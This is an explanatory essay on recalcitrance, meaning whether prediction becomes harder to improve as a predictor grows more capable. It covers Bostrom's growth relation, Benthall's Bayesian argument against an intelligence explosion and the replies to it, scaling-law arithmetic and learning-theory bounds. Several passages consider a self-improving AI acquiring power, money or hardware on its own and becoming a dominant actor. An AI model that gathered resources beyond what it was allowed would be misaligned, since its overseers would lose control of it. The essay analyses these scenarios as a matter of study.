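# Does prediction get harder to improve as a predictor becomes more capable?

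## What recalcitrance means and how prediction is scored

A predictor is any system that assigns probabilities or values to outcomes it has not yet seen, such as a weather model, a panel of economists, or a language model estimating the next word. People can usually improve a predictor by spending more on it, and the question is whether each further improvement costs more than the last. The answer can depend on whether we count error that no predictor could remove. Suppose a weather service replaces its computer with one a hundred times as fast, and the average error of its rain forecasts falls from 0.26 to 0.18, on a scale where lower is better. It later upgrades to a machine a hundred times as fast again, and the error falls from 0.18 to 0.14. The second upgrade reduced total error by half as much as the first, so by that measure prediction seems to have become harder to improve. But if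 0.10 of the error comes from chance, which no computer can remove, then the removable error fell from 0.16 to 0.08 and then to 0.04. Each upgrade halved the removable error, so by this measure prediction has not become harder to improve.

### Bostrom's relation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a vocabulary for this kind of question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which asks how fast a machine of roughly human intelligence might become far more intelligent than people. Recalcitrance, in his usage, is the resistance of a system to improvement: the effort or resources needed for one more unit of gain. Optimization power is the effort that people, or the system itself, put into improving it. The relation between them is

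dI/dt = O/R

where I is intelligence, t is time, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. A team that doubles its effort doubles the pace, and if recalcitrance doubles, the pace halves.

When a system does most of the work of improving itself, O depends on I, and doubling the system's intelligence may double the effort that goes into the next improvement. If R hasn't changed, intelligence then grows twice as fast and each gain speeds up the next, which is what people mean by an intelligence explosion. If R has doubled too, the pace stays the same and intelligence grows linearly.

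Bostrom expected recalcitrance to vary considerably between paths. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter for an online reading group, lists steeply diminishing returns for public health and diet, high recalcitrance for whole organisations, and possibly very low recalcitrance for AI, where a project might buy more hardware or let a system absorb what humanity has already written. One reader objected that developers would probably use up such gains on the way to human-level AI, leaving few for afterwards. The objection seems reasonable, and it shows that recalcitrance depends on what people have already tried.

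Bostrom said his equations were "intended for illustration only" and cautioned that recalcitrance could not stay constant as a system neared the physical limits of information processing. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to a critical review of the book, quotes both remarks.

Rising recalcitrance alone also does not determine whether growth speeds up or slows down, because the capacity to do research can grow too. Economists have a counterpart to Bostrom's relation in which ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and Tadepalli (2026) applied it to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his model, every improvement takes more research effort than the one before, but progress still accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research effort produces more than one doubling of research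 capacity.

Recalcitrance is hard to measure for intelligence as a whole because nobody agrees on a scale for intelligence. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, noted that Bostrom gave no units for his quantities and proposed looking at narrower tasks, above all prediction. He argued that a system can improve its predictions only so far by rewriting its own algorithms, and he offered this as a reason, though not a decisive one, to doubt an intelligence explosion. Even if his argument is wrong, prediction is a good test case because it helps with a wide range of goals, statisticians have studied it for a long time, and anyone can score a prediction once the outcome is known.

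### Scoring a forecast

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave rain an 80% chance scores 0.22 if it rains (−ln 0.8) and 1.61 if it stays dry (−ln 0.2). Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text by lowering the models' average log loss.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) if it rains and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it stays dry.

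For numerical outcomes such as tomorrow's temperature, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It is the Brier score at each possible threshold ("at most 20 degrees", "at most 20.1 degrees" and so on), added up along the scale. A forecast that splits its probability evenly between 20 and 22 degrees scores 0.5 degrees if the temperature turns out to be 20, because the Brier score is 0.25 over the two degrees between them. If the forecast had put all its probability on 22, the CRPS would be 2 degrees, the difference between the forecast and the actual temperature.

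The same improvement can be large under log loss and small under the Brier score. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 0.1% chance and another gave it 1%, their log losses differ widely, at 6.91 and 4.61, but their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.980. Someone who works on rare disasters and someone who works on everyday rain could therefore compare the same two models and disagree about how much progress there had been.

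With all of these scores, a forecaster gets the best average result by stating the true probability. If the true chance of rain, given everything the forecaster can observe, is 70%, then forecasting 70% every time gives an average Brier score of 0.21, while forecasting 90% every time gives 0.25. The 0.21 is the irreducible error, or floor, which remains even for the best possible predictor with the given inputs. The other 0.04 of the 0.25 is the excess error, which a better predictor could remove.

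The floor depends on the given inputs, so the forecaster can lower it only by getting new inputs, not by making better use of the old ones. Suppose a barometer lets the forecaster divide the days with a 70% chance of rain into two equally common kinds, one with a 95% chance and one with a 45% chance. The floor then drops from 0.21 to about 0.15.

### Harder in which unit?

Researchers often describe how error falls as computing power grows with a formula of this shape:

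error = E + A·C^(−a)

C is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into the predictor. E is the floor. A is the excess error at one unit of compute, and a is the scaling exponent, which sets how quickly the excess shrinks. A formula of this kind fitted to data is called a scaling law. The weather service's two upgrades fit it with E = 0.10, A = 0.16 and a = 0.15, if its old computer counts as one unit of compute.

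Now ask what it costs to take equal bites of 0.04 out of the excess error.

| Excess error | Compute needed | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 1 | |
| 0.12 | 6.8 | 6.8 times |
| 0.08 | 102 | 15 times |
| 0.04 | 10,300 | 102 times |
| 0 | no finite amount suffices | |

On this reckoning recalcitrance rises steeply, and for the last bite it is infinite.

Cutting the excess in half gives a different picture. To go from compute C₁ to a larger amount C₂ that halves the excess, one needs A·C₂^(−a) to equal half of A·C₁^(−a). Both A and E drop out, which leaves

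C₂/C₁ = 2^(1/a)

For a = 0.15, this factor is about 100 for every halving, from the first to the tenth. A smaller exponent makes it much larger. With a = 0.05 it is about a million, which is the figure Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) derived from OpenAI's 2020 language-model training runs, treating all of the loss as removable. Even when the factor is constant, the compute required keeps growing. At a factor of 100, the weather service needs a hundred units of compute to get the first halving and ten thousand to get the second.

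A third option is to define skill as the logarithm of 1/(excess error), so that each halving of excess error adds the same amount of skill. Then skill = a·ln C − ln A, and solving for C gives C = A^(1/a)·e^(skill/a), so the compute needed grows exponentially with skill. At a = 0.15, each additional unit of skill multiplies the compute needed by nearly 800. Defining skill as 1/(excess error) raised to the power 1/a would instead make recalcitrance constant, because that quantity is proportional to compute. This would be an odd unit to choose, but it is mathematically valid.

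All of these describe the same predictor on the same machines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives an example from chess, where players' Elo ratings are logarithms of an underlying measure of strength. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line, which is equivalent to exponential growth in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, from the reading group on Bostrom's book, had raised the same problem, asking whether a more powerful computer is twice as smart because it computes twice as many square roots, or smarter by a fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a fixed number of days further ahead.

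The claim that prediction gets harder to improve is therefore incomplete without a unit. The factor 2^(1/a) is probably the least arbitrary choice, because it is a ratio and rescaling the score or the compute doesn't change it. Tadepalli similarly asks how many doublings of output each doubling of effort produces for technology in general, which he says has "no natural units".

Even the ratio depends on the floor, which nobody observes directly. If the raw errors were the same but the weather service's true floor were 0.12 instead of 0.10, its two upgrades would have removed 57% and then 67% of the excess error, and improvement would seem to be getting easier. With a floor of 0.05, they would have removed 38% and then 31%, and improvement would seem to be getting harder.

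### Cost, ceilings and value

Three claims tend to run together in arguments about diminishing returns, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

One is that further gains take more resources as a predictor improves. Everything in the table above bears on this, and it can be true even when there is no ceiling. With E = 0 and a = 0.05, error can get arbitrarily close to zero, but each halving requires multiplying resources by about a million.

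Recalcitrance can also mean that gains stop at a floor. With a fair coin, for example, anyone who says 50% scores 0.25 on every toss, and no one can do better in the long run. The floor is harder to identify in real cases, because errors can stop falling for reasons other than irreducible error. Ord lists several limits that an improving AI system might hit, including the training data, the current kind of algorithm and the current kind of chip, as well as problems that would defeat even an optimal reasoner because the domain is chaotic or full of other agents. A plateau in one family of models may therefore reflect only the limits of that family.

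Changing the scale can also hide a ceiling. If a system's rate of correct answers climbs to 100%, its average time between failures goes to infinity, which Ord notes is not paradoxical. Similarly, the logarithmic measure of skill rises without limit as the error approaches its floor, so a graph of skill may show no sign of a ceiling that is clear on a graph of error.

The remaining claim is that gains are worth less. This depends on what people do with forecasts, which scoring rules don't capture. A fruit grower who covers her trees whenever the chance of frost exceeds 30% doesn't benefit when a model correctly raises a forecast from 80% to 90%, but a correct change from 25% to 35% may save the crop. So value can fall off faster than accuracy improves. But Forethought points out that financial returns might instead grow much faster than technical measures of quality, which would make very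 expensive gains in accuracy worth paying for.

### More resources or better design

Bostrom's O covers any effort to improve a system, and this lumps together two rather different activities. Buying compute means raising C and moving along a given curve. Working on design means changing the curve, for example by finding a training method that reaches the same error with less compute. (New inputs, like the barometer, do something else again and lower E.)

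According to Forethought, which used estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, the compute behind leading AI models was growing about fourfold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year. Together these are equivalent to a twelvefold annual increase in compute. With the weather service's exponent of 0.15, the better algorithms alone would cut the excess error by about 15% a year, and the two together would halve it roughly every 1.9 years. Progress can therefore look quite steady over time, even though each halving takes a hundredfold increase in compute or the equivalent in better algorithms, for as long as people can sustain that growth.

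Forethought adds that algorithmic refinements of this sort have lowered the scaling law's constant factor without changing its exponent. Raising the exponent would matter far more. If it doubled from 0.15 to 0.30, each halving would require about 10 times the resources instead of about 100 times. The essay takes the human mind, which learns without an internet's worth of text, as a sign that much more efficient ways of learning exist, but does not say how to find one.

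Design work has its own recalcitrance, measured in research effort instead of machines, and there is no reason it should follow the same curve. AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, each of which they can discover only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing the size of a model with the amount of data.

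## The argument from Bayesian inference, and the replies

Benthall's argument is about a predictor redesigning itself without new machines or new observations. He wrote the paper in 2015 and posted it online for comment in 2017.

### Four ways to improve a Bayesian predictor

Bostrom had argued that a machine would try to become more intelligent whatever its goals were, because intelligence helps with almost any goal. Benthall accepts this and asks whether the machine would succeed. He argues that to become more intelligent in some domain, a system must get better at predicting what happens there. Breaking into a computer network requires predicting how the network will respond, and manipulating people requires predicting how they will react. Self-improvement requires prediction too. So if prediction is very hard to improve, no system can set off an intelligence explosion by itself.

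He models prediction with Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise one's belief in a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

P(H|D) = P(D|H)·P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D|H) is the probability of seeing those data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the probability of seeing them averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The result, P(H|D), is the posterior.

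Suppose a car insurer believes that 10% of drivers are reckless. It also believes that a reckless driver has a 30% chance of an accident in any year, and a careful driver a 5% chance. If a new customer has an accident, the probability that he is reckless rises from 10% to 40% (0.03 divided by 0.075). The insurer's estimate of his chance of an accident the next year rises from 7.5% to 15%.

According to Benthall, a predictor like this can improve in accuracy, speed, prior or data. The insurer could compute the 40% more exactly or faster. Exactness matters because most real systems only approximate the update. The insurer could also start from a figure closer to the true share of reckless drivers, or get better data, such as the customer's speeding tickets. More data does not always help, because a biased sample can make forecasts worse even when the predictor handles it perfectly.

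His table lists a limit and a recalcitrance for each of these factors. For accuracy, the limit is the perfect update, and recalcitrance becomes infinite as the system reaches it, since a correct calculation can't be made more correct. For speed, the limit is the hardware, and recalcitrance becomes infinite there too. For the prior, the limit is the true prior, and recalcitrance is infinite from the start. A prior is by definition what the system believes before it learns anything, so the system has no intelligent way to change it. Data have no limit, and their recalcitrance is unknown because it depends on the environment.

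A system that has used up its improvements in accuracy and speed must therefore get further gains from outside, through faster hardware and better data. If these become harder to find as the system improves, recalcitrance rises with intelligence. Benthall concluded that people who worry about AI should focus more on who controls computing hardware and data storage, and less on algorithms.

### Are the limits close?

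When Benthall posted the paper on a discussion forum, one reader objected that he had shown only that self-improvement must stop somewhere, which hardly anyone disputes. A stopping point far above human intelligence would make little difference to whether an explosion happens.

Let recalcitrance be 1/(1 − I/M), where I is the system's intelligence, M is the highest intelligence a system can reach, and human intelligence is 1. Recalcitrance starts at 1 and becomes infinite as I approaches M, as in the table, but how soon it rises depends on M. If M is 2, recalcitrance has already doubled at the human level, whereas if M is a million, it has risen by only 0.1% when the system is a thousand times as intelligent as a human. Another reader agreed that Benthall had claimed too much but defended part of the argument, saying that exponential growth in the real world always flattens into an S-curve.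 Mould in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both follow such a curve, but they differ in scale.

The limit on accuracy is probably very far away. Suppose the insurer has 50 facts about each driver, any of which may bear on accidents. There are 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, possible combinations of relevant facts, and a computer that checks a billion a second needs 13 days to get through them. With 100 facts it would need about 40 trillion years. Nobody computes the full update in problems like this, and much of the skill lies in approximating it well. One reply to Benthall made the same point and added that if reasoning were only repeated use of Bayes' rule, people would differ only in how fast they think and what they have seen. The need to approximate leaves a lot of room for better algorithms. But each extra fact also doubles the work of an exact update, which gives some support to the idea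 of rising recalcitrance.

The claim about priors seems weaker. The insurer's 10% is a prior for the new customer, but the insurer could have worked it out from earlier customers' records, which would make it the posterior of an earlier inference. According to the reply that stressed approximation, learning good priors is also a large part of becoming capable. Benthall could fairly answer that this is improvement through data, but then much of the possible improvement would come from data, the factor whose recalcitrance he called unknown.

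A system may also have far more data available than it has learned from. According to the same reply, an AI with internet access could process only a small fraction of the internet in a reasonable time. Developers have since trained language models on a great deal of internet text, so less of it remains unused, though better algorithms may still learn more from the same text.

Some learning needs no new observations. The Go program AlphaGo studied human games and played against itself, and became strong enough to beat a leading professional. Self-play worked because the rules of Go are fully known, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. But a system that simulated human conversations would only be relying on its existing model of people, and it would have to check that model against what people actually do.

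Another reader of Benthall's post suggested that many limited improvements could combine into a very large one. If a system could improve itself in about thirty ways, and each levelled off after a fivefold gain, the total gain would be around 10²¹-fold. That assumes the gains multiply, which is doubtful. The gains from a faster algorithm and a faster chip may multiply, but those from two methods of correcting the same error do not.

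The argument also applies only to a system that improves without outside resources. In one reply, a hypothetical AI as capable as a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, running on the power of a thousand light bulbs, could probably work out how to get more power. This assumes that the AI has already reached that level, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. But a much less capable system could earn money and spend it on hardware and data, and the Bayesian model doesn't show how much it would improve as a result.

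### How fast must recalcitrance rise?

Benthall also offers a growth model. He sets optimization power at a·I + b, where a·I is the system's own contribution and b comes from outside, for example from a team of researchers. Recalcitrance is c·I + d. The rate of improvement is then

dI/dt = (a·I + b)/(c·I + d)

where all four constants are positive. If c were zero, recalcitrance would be constant and intelligence would grow exponentially. With c above zero, b and d matter less and less as I increases, and the rate tends to a/c. Intelligence ends up growing linearly, so on his account there is no explosion.

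He says that the rate approaches a/c from below, but this is true only if a·d is greater than b·c, because the slope of the rate with respect to I is (a·d − b·c)/(c·I + d)². If a, b and c are all 1 and d is 10, the rate climbs from 0.18 towards 1 as I increases from 1. If b is 10 and d is 1 instead, it falls from 5.5 towards 1.

The rate of improvement is likely to fall when outsiders do most of the work of improving a system, because their effort stays the same while recalcitrance rises. The system's own contribution can be tiny at first. *Superintelligence 6* gives the hypothetical example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the company's next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast.

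Whether the rate rises or falls, the model ends in linear growth, but it does not determine when that growth begins. If a and d are 1, c is 0.001 and b is small enough to ignore, recalcitrance rises with intelligence (I), as Benthall requires, but only doubles by the time I reaches 1,000. Intelligence then grows from 1 to 1,000 in 7.9 units of time, compared with 6.9 if recalcitrance had stayed constant. Benthall's model therefore allows growth that most people would call an explosion.

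To see how fast recalcitrance has to rise, suppose there is no outside help, so O = I, and recalcitrance is a power of I, so R = I^k. Then dI/dt = I^(1−k), and a system that starts at I = 1 follows I = (1 + k·t)^(1/k), or e^t if k is 0.

| k | Recalcitrance when intelligence doubles | Intelligence at time t | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | e^t (exponential) | 6.9 |
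| 0.1 | up 7% | (1 + 0.1t)¹⁰ | 10 |
| 1/2 | up 41% | (1 + t/2)² (quadratic) | 61 |
| 1 | doubles | 1 + t (linear) | 999 |
| 2 | quadruples | √(1 + 2t) (square root) | 500,000 |

Growth is exponential when k is 0. If k is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential but still accelerates. At k = 0.1, for example, a thousandfold gain takes less than one and a half times as long as it would under exponential growth. Growth is linear at k = 1 and slower above that. If k is negative, so that recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential.

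The reply about priors and approximations had identified this threshold. According to that reply, recalcitrance would have to increase at least linearly with intelligence "in the range of interest", and Benthall had given little support for that. This seems to be the most damaging reply. Benthall does say that a system would probably find the easiest improvements first and then have to search harder for the rest, which is a good reason to think k is above 0, but not that it is 1 or more. The limits in his table do not give a value for k either.

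Setting O = I also fixes the unit of intelligence, since a system twice as intelligent now means one that supplies twice the research effort. Other units give other values of k. For the weather service, whose excess error shrank with an exponent of 0.15, intelligence could be defined as 1 divided by the excess error. The compute needed is then proportional to I^6.7 (6.7 is 1/0.15), and the extra compute needed for one more unit of intelligence is proportional to I^5.7, so k is 5.7. Growth would then become very slow if a predictor with half the excess error did only twice as much research. For intelligence to grow at a steady pace on this scale, each halving of the excess error would have to multiply the research effort by about 50. Steeply rising recalcitrance in prediction is therefore not enough to determine how fast intelligence will grow without knowing how much a better predictor adds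 to research.

### Bostrom on rising recalcitrance

Benthall writes that Bostrom does not mention that recalcitrance might increase with intelligence, which is wrong as stated. Besides the physical limits of computing and the diminishing returns from public health and diet, *Superintelligence 6* reports several other cases from Bostrom's chapter. He expected drugs that improve thinking to have diminishing returns, and the internet to become harder to improve as people use up the easy gains. He thought genetic enhancement would get easier as methods improved and then harder again. For computer emulations of human brains, he expected recalcitrance to fall once the first ones worked, because changing software is cheaper than scanning brains, and then to rise as returns diminished.

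But the criticism does hold for the part of the book that matters most here. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably stay level or drop when AI reached human level, in part because one missing insight might suddenly make a nearly complete system work. He called the later point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself "crossover". The summary *Superintelligence 6* lists, as a step in his argument, that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence. It cites pages of the chapter for several other steps but not for this one. So Bostrom knew that recalcitrance could rise, but he seems to have assumed that it would not rise much during the period when an explosion would happen.

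Readers in the group found this part of Bostrom's case poorly supported. One commenter said that large projects seldom have a decisive last insight, and that one could make the same argument about any technology. The commenter added that two of Bostrom's other points about algorithms explain why people might mistake low recalcitrance for high, but do not show that it is low.

### How much room there is above humans

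Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* responds in part to the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom the 2016 draft quotes at length. Lawrence argued that uncertainty builds up as one looks further ahead, until extra computing power no longer helps, and that this limits how intelligent anything can be. Sotala agrees that intelligence is largely skill at prediction and that prediction has real limits, but thinks AI could still go well beyond human ability, because the existence of a limit doesn't mean humans are near it.

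Biology gives one reason to think humans are not near the point where returns to intelligence fall sharply. The size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of its nerve signals all restrict the size of the human brain. These limits are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if returns started to fall sharply at the level human biology allows. This is a reasonable guess about where that point lies, but not a measurement. Sotala allows that returns to intelligence may have been diminishing all along, though not enough to stop evolution from selecting for more of it, and expects them to diminish sharply at some unknown point.

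The paper also draws on forecasting tournaments, in which superforecasters (people whose past forecasts were among the most accurate) predicted events 300 days away better than other participants predicted events 100 days away. At least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on forecasts covering many questions, so Sotala infers that they probably did not consider vastly more factors than everyone else. If so, better prediction does not always take exponentially more work. But because the comparison is between people, it shows only that ordinary forecasters are well short of what is possible, and doesn't establish how much the best ones could improve.

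What counts as predictable has also changed over time. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory of the atmosphere, and Sotala suggests that human behaviour may become more predictable in a similar way. Computer models given people's Facebook "likes" judged those people's personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. In a domain that looks hopeless to today's forecasters, the lowest achievable error may therefore be lower than they think, particularly if someone finds new inputs.

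Sotala also cites a long-running study of exceptionally gifted young people, in which those with higher ability achieved more, even at the very top. About 1% of the general population hold a patent, compared with 3.8% of the lowest quarter of the study's top-1% group, 7.5% of the highest quarter, and 19% of a group selected as the top one in 10,000. These figures are some evidence of what extra ability is worth, but they reveal little about recalcitrance, because they don't show what it would take to move someone from one group to the next, and schooling and motivation may account for part of the difference.

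The paper became more cautious in revision. The abstract of the 2016 draft said that the limits of prediction hardly seemed to put a meaningful upper bound on AI, and that AI systems might plausibly become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks. The revised abstract drops both statements and says only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, a more modest claim that fits the evidence better.

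### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) avoided estimating recalcitrance separately by asking about the returns on cognitive reinvestment: when a system uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, how much further improvement does each improvement bring? One possible answer is the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", that a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

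Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. While this number was below 1, the neutron level rose a little and then levelled off each time Fermi's team pulled out a control rod. When the number reached 1.0006, the neutron level kept climbing and doubled every two minutes.

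The ratio of each period's gain in intelligence to the previous period's gain can serve as the same kind of factor. In the power-law model above, it is greater than 1 when k is below 1, exactly 1 when k is 1, and less than 1 when k is above 1. Unlike the nuclear factor, which can stay fixed during a reaction, this ratio changes as the system improves. At k = 1/2, it starts at 1.4 and falls towards 1, so each gain is larger than the last, but by a shrinking proportion.

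One of the three outcomes Yudkowsky describes is a "fizzle", in which an exponential increase in computing power brings only a linear gain in performance, as happens with many problems in computer science. A system that puts work w into improving itself then gets back log(w). If w is 1,000, it gains 6.908, and if it reinvests that gain as well, the total gain settles at 6.915. Even when recalcitrance is constant, a system's intelligence will grow barely faster than linearly if its research effort grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence.

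In "combustion", the factor is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades as many intelligent people have reinvested their discoveries, and AI might just speed this up gradually. In an "explosion", the factor is well above 1 because an AI can reinvest in its own speed, size and basic algorithms, which humans have never been able to do with their brains.

Yudkowsky's evidence for an explosion comes from human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so each large gain in intelligence apparently did not require exponentially more evolutionary effort. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument greatly oversimplified. Sotala repeats his related point that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. But better brains may explain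 less of the difference between the two species than it seems. One reader of Benthall's post suggested that humans gained a new source of data, the ideas that other people had already worked out. If that is right, much of the gain came through data, the one factor whose recalcitrance Benthall left open.

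## What learning theory proves about the cost of better prediction

Benthall called the recalcitrance of data unknown because it depends on the environment. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how error falls as a learner gets more examples, can fill in part of his table. Given some assumptions about the environment, researchers can calculate how much more data each cut in excess error requires. Each halving of the excess error takes twice the data under some assumptions and millions of times as much under others.

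### Few unknowns or many variables

Suppose the car insurer sorts drivers into 100 types and estimates an accident rate for each type from its records. Its model then has 100 parameters, meaning numbers that it must learn from data. For a model with K parameters, the excess log loss after n observations is roughly

K/(2n)

*Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation and Stochastic Matrix Factorization* (2017) gives this as a known result for "regular" models, in which different parameter values lead to different predictions. The result also requires that some setting of the parameters match the truth exactly.

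With records of 10,000 drivers, the insurer has an excess log loss of 0.005. Another 10,000 records cut this to 0.0025, and 10,000 more cut it only to 0.0017. Each extra record reduces the loss by less than the one before, but halving the excess loss always takes twice the data, which corresponds to a scaling-law exponent of 1. This holds only once there are many drivers of each type. If accident rates also depend on facts in the records that the 100 types don't capture, the insurer's error will level off above the floor, however many drivers it insures.

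Neural networks are not regular, because many settings of their internal weights give identical predictions. For such models, *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) derives an excess of λ/n, where λ measures the effective complexity of the model. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), λ is smaller than K/2 whenever a whole curve or surface of settings is equally good. So this redundancy reduces the excess, but halving the excess still takes twice the data. The result applies to a Bayesian predictor that averages over all the settings. Researchers don't yet know whether it also describes gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that developers use to train networks.

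The insurer might not want to assume 100 types. It could assume only that the expected cost of a driver's claims varies smoothly with d facts about the driver, such as age and yearly mileage. If the function has s derivatives, a classical result in statistics is that the excess squared error of the best method falls as

n^(−2s/(2s+d))

in the worst case. To estimate the cost for one driver, the insurer needs records of similar drivers. If it divides each fact into ten ranges, one fact gives ten groups of drivers and six facts give a million, most of them empty. Smoothness helps because it lets the insurer learn from drivers who are less similar.

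With s = 2, the costs are as follows.

| Facts about each driver (d) | Exponent | Data needed to halve the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 20 | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 100 | 0.04 | 67 million times |

With 100 facts, the insurer would run out of drivers before the first halving. But these figures are for the hardest function that fits the assumptions, and real functions may be much easier to learn. If the cost of claims depends on only four of the 100 facts and the insurer knows which four, each halving takes four times the data. The same is true if all 100 facts matter but the function is smooth enough that s is 50.

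### Diminishing returns from a longer record

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, proved a result that does not depend on a particular kind of model. They measured how much information the past holds about the future, which they called predictive information. Let S(T) be the entropy of a record of length T, meaning the average uncertainty about its contents before anyone has seen it. The information that a record of length T holds about the next stretch, of length T′, is

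S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′)

Entropy grows roughly in proportion to the length of the record, but any part exactly proportional to length cancels out of this sum. Predictive information therefore comes only from the part that grows more slowly than the record. Once a record is long enough, doubling its length less than doubles the information it holds about the future, even if that future goes on forever. In a footnote, Bialek and colleagues call this a law of diminishing returns.

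Each new observation adds information equal to the excess log loss that an ideal predictor still has at that point. If the rules behind the data stay the same, this excess never rises, and it tends to zero.

How quickly it does so depends on how much there is to learn. Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. In one chain, every spin influenced its neighbours with the same fixed strength, and predictive information soon stopped growing. In another, the strength changed every 400,000 spins, so there was always one number to learn, and the information grew with the logarithm of the record's length. In the third, distant spins also influenced each other, more weakly the further apart they were. The information then grew as a power of the length, because longer records kept revealing fainter influences. For a model with K parameters,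 predictive information after n observations grows as (K/2)·ln n. Each observation therefore adds K/(2n), the same rate as for the insurer's 100 types.

Diminishing returns in this sense can still include sudden improvements. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and then repeats the same sequence of results forever. A person who knows about the repetition can do no better than chance at predicting the first 1,000 results, but makes no errors after that. The theorem also assumes that the predictor already makes perfect use of its record and that the record changes only by getting longer, so it doesn't limit what the insurer could gain from a new kind of input, such as speeding tickets, or from a better way of analysing its existing records.

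### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. He later proved a limit on its total error. Suppose a k-bit program can generate the data, a sequence of bits (zeros and ones), and count the error at each step as the probability the predictor gave to the wrong bit. These errors add up to at most k·ln 2 plus a constant, however long the sequence is, according to *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026). For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is 693 plus the constant. If the constant is small, the average error over the first million bits would be at most about 0.0007.

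When the program gives only the probability of each bit, the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities add up, on average, to at most half the previous bound, or about 347 plus a constant.

Solomonoff's result weakens Benthall's claim that a system cannot make up for a poor prior. Solomonoff's predictor starts with a prior that contains no specific information about the source, but this adds only a limited amount of error in total. With enough data, its disadvantage against a predictor that used the true probabilities from the start becomes negligible.

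But the bound doesn't account for the computation required. No computer can run the predictor exactly, because that would require knowing what every possible program will eventually output. Algorithms can approximate it, but *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) reports a proof by Solomonoff that any predictor meeting the probabilistic bound must be incomputable. So a predictor can learn from very little data and still be useless in practice.

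The bound is also small only when the whole source of the data is simple. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is short, but a program that generates realistic films would be enormous, so the bound is of little help. They proved that if a k-bit program can do the sorting within a fixed time limit, the squared errors on the labels add up to at most a polynomial in k, however complicated the films are. For simple patterns in general, their best bound is exponential in k. They also showed that the unsquared errors can add up without limit, though very slowly.

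### Why language may be slow to learn

None of these results predicts the exponent for a real language model. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, tried to predict it from measurements of the text itself. Their theory covers the case where the amount of training text, rather than model size or computing power, limits performance.

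A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Tokens are more weakly related the farther apart they are, and the strongest correlation between two tokens at distance n falls roughly as n^(−β).

To learn from a correlation, a model must distinguish it from chance. With P tokens of training text, random fluctuations in measured correlations are about P^(−1/2) in size. If correlations shrink with distance n as n^(−β), the model can use a correlation at distance n only if P is larger than about n^(2β). It can therefore look back about P^(1/(2β)) tokens, a distance that grows with the amount of training text.

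More distant tokens also tell the model less. Even a perfect predictor that sees the previous n tokens remains uncertain about the next one, and the part of this uncertainty that a longer context could remove falls as n^(−γ). Substituting the distance that P tokens of training text allow gives

excess log loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The scaling exponent is therefore γ/(2β), which is small when distant correlations are weak (large β) or when looking further back removes little uncertainty (small γ).

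Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of AI-written short stories, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured γ and β, then compared the predicted exponent with the one they observed when training models on different amounts of text. They fitted the observed exponent several times, starting with the five smallest amounts of text and adding larger ones.

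| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed, five smallest amounts | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, all amounts fitted | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Data needed to halve the excess, if the prediction is right | 43 times | 137 times |

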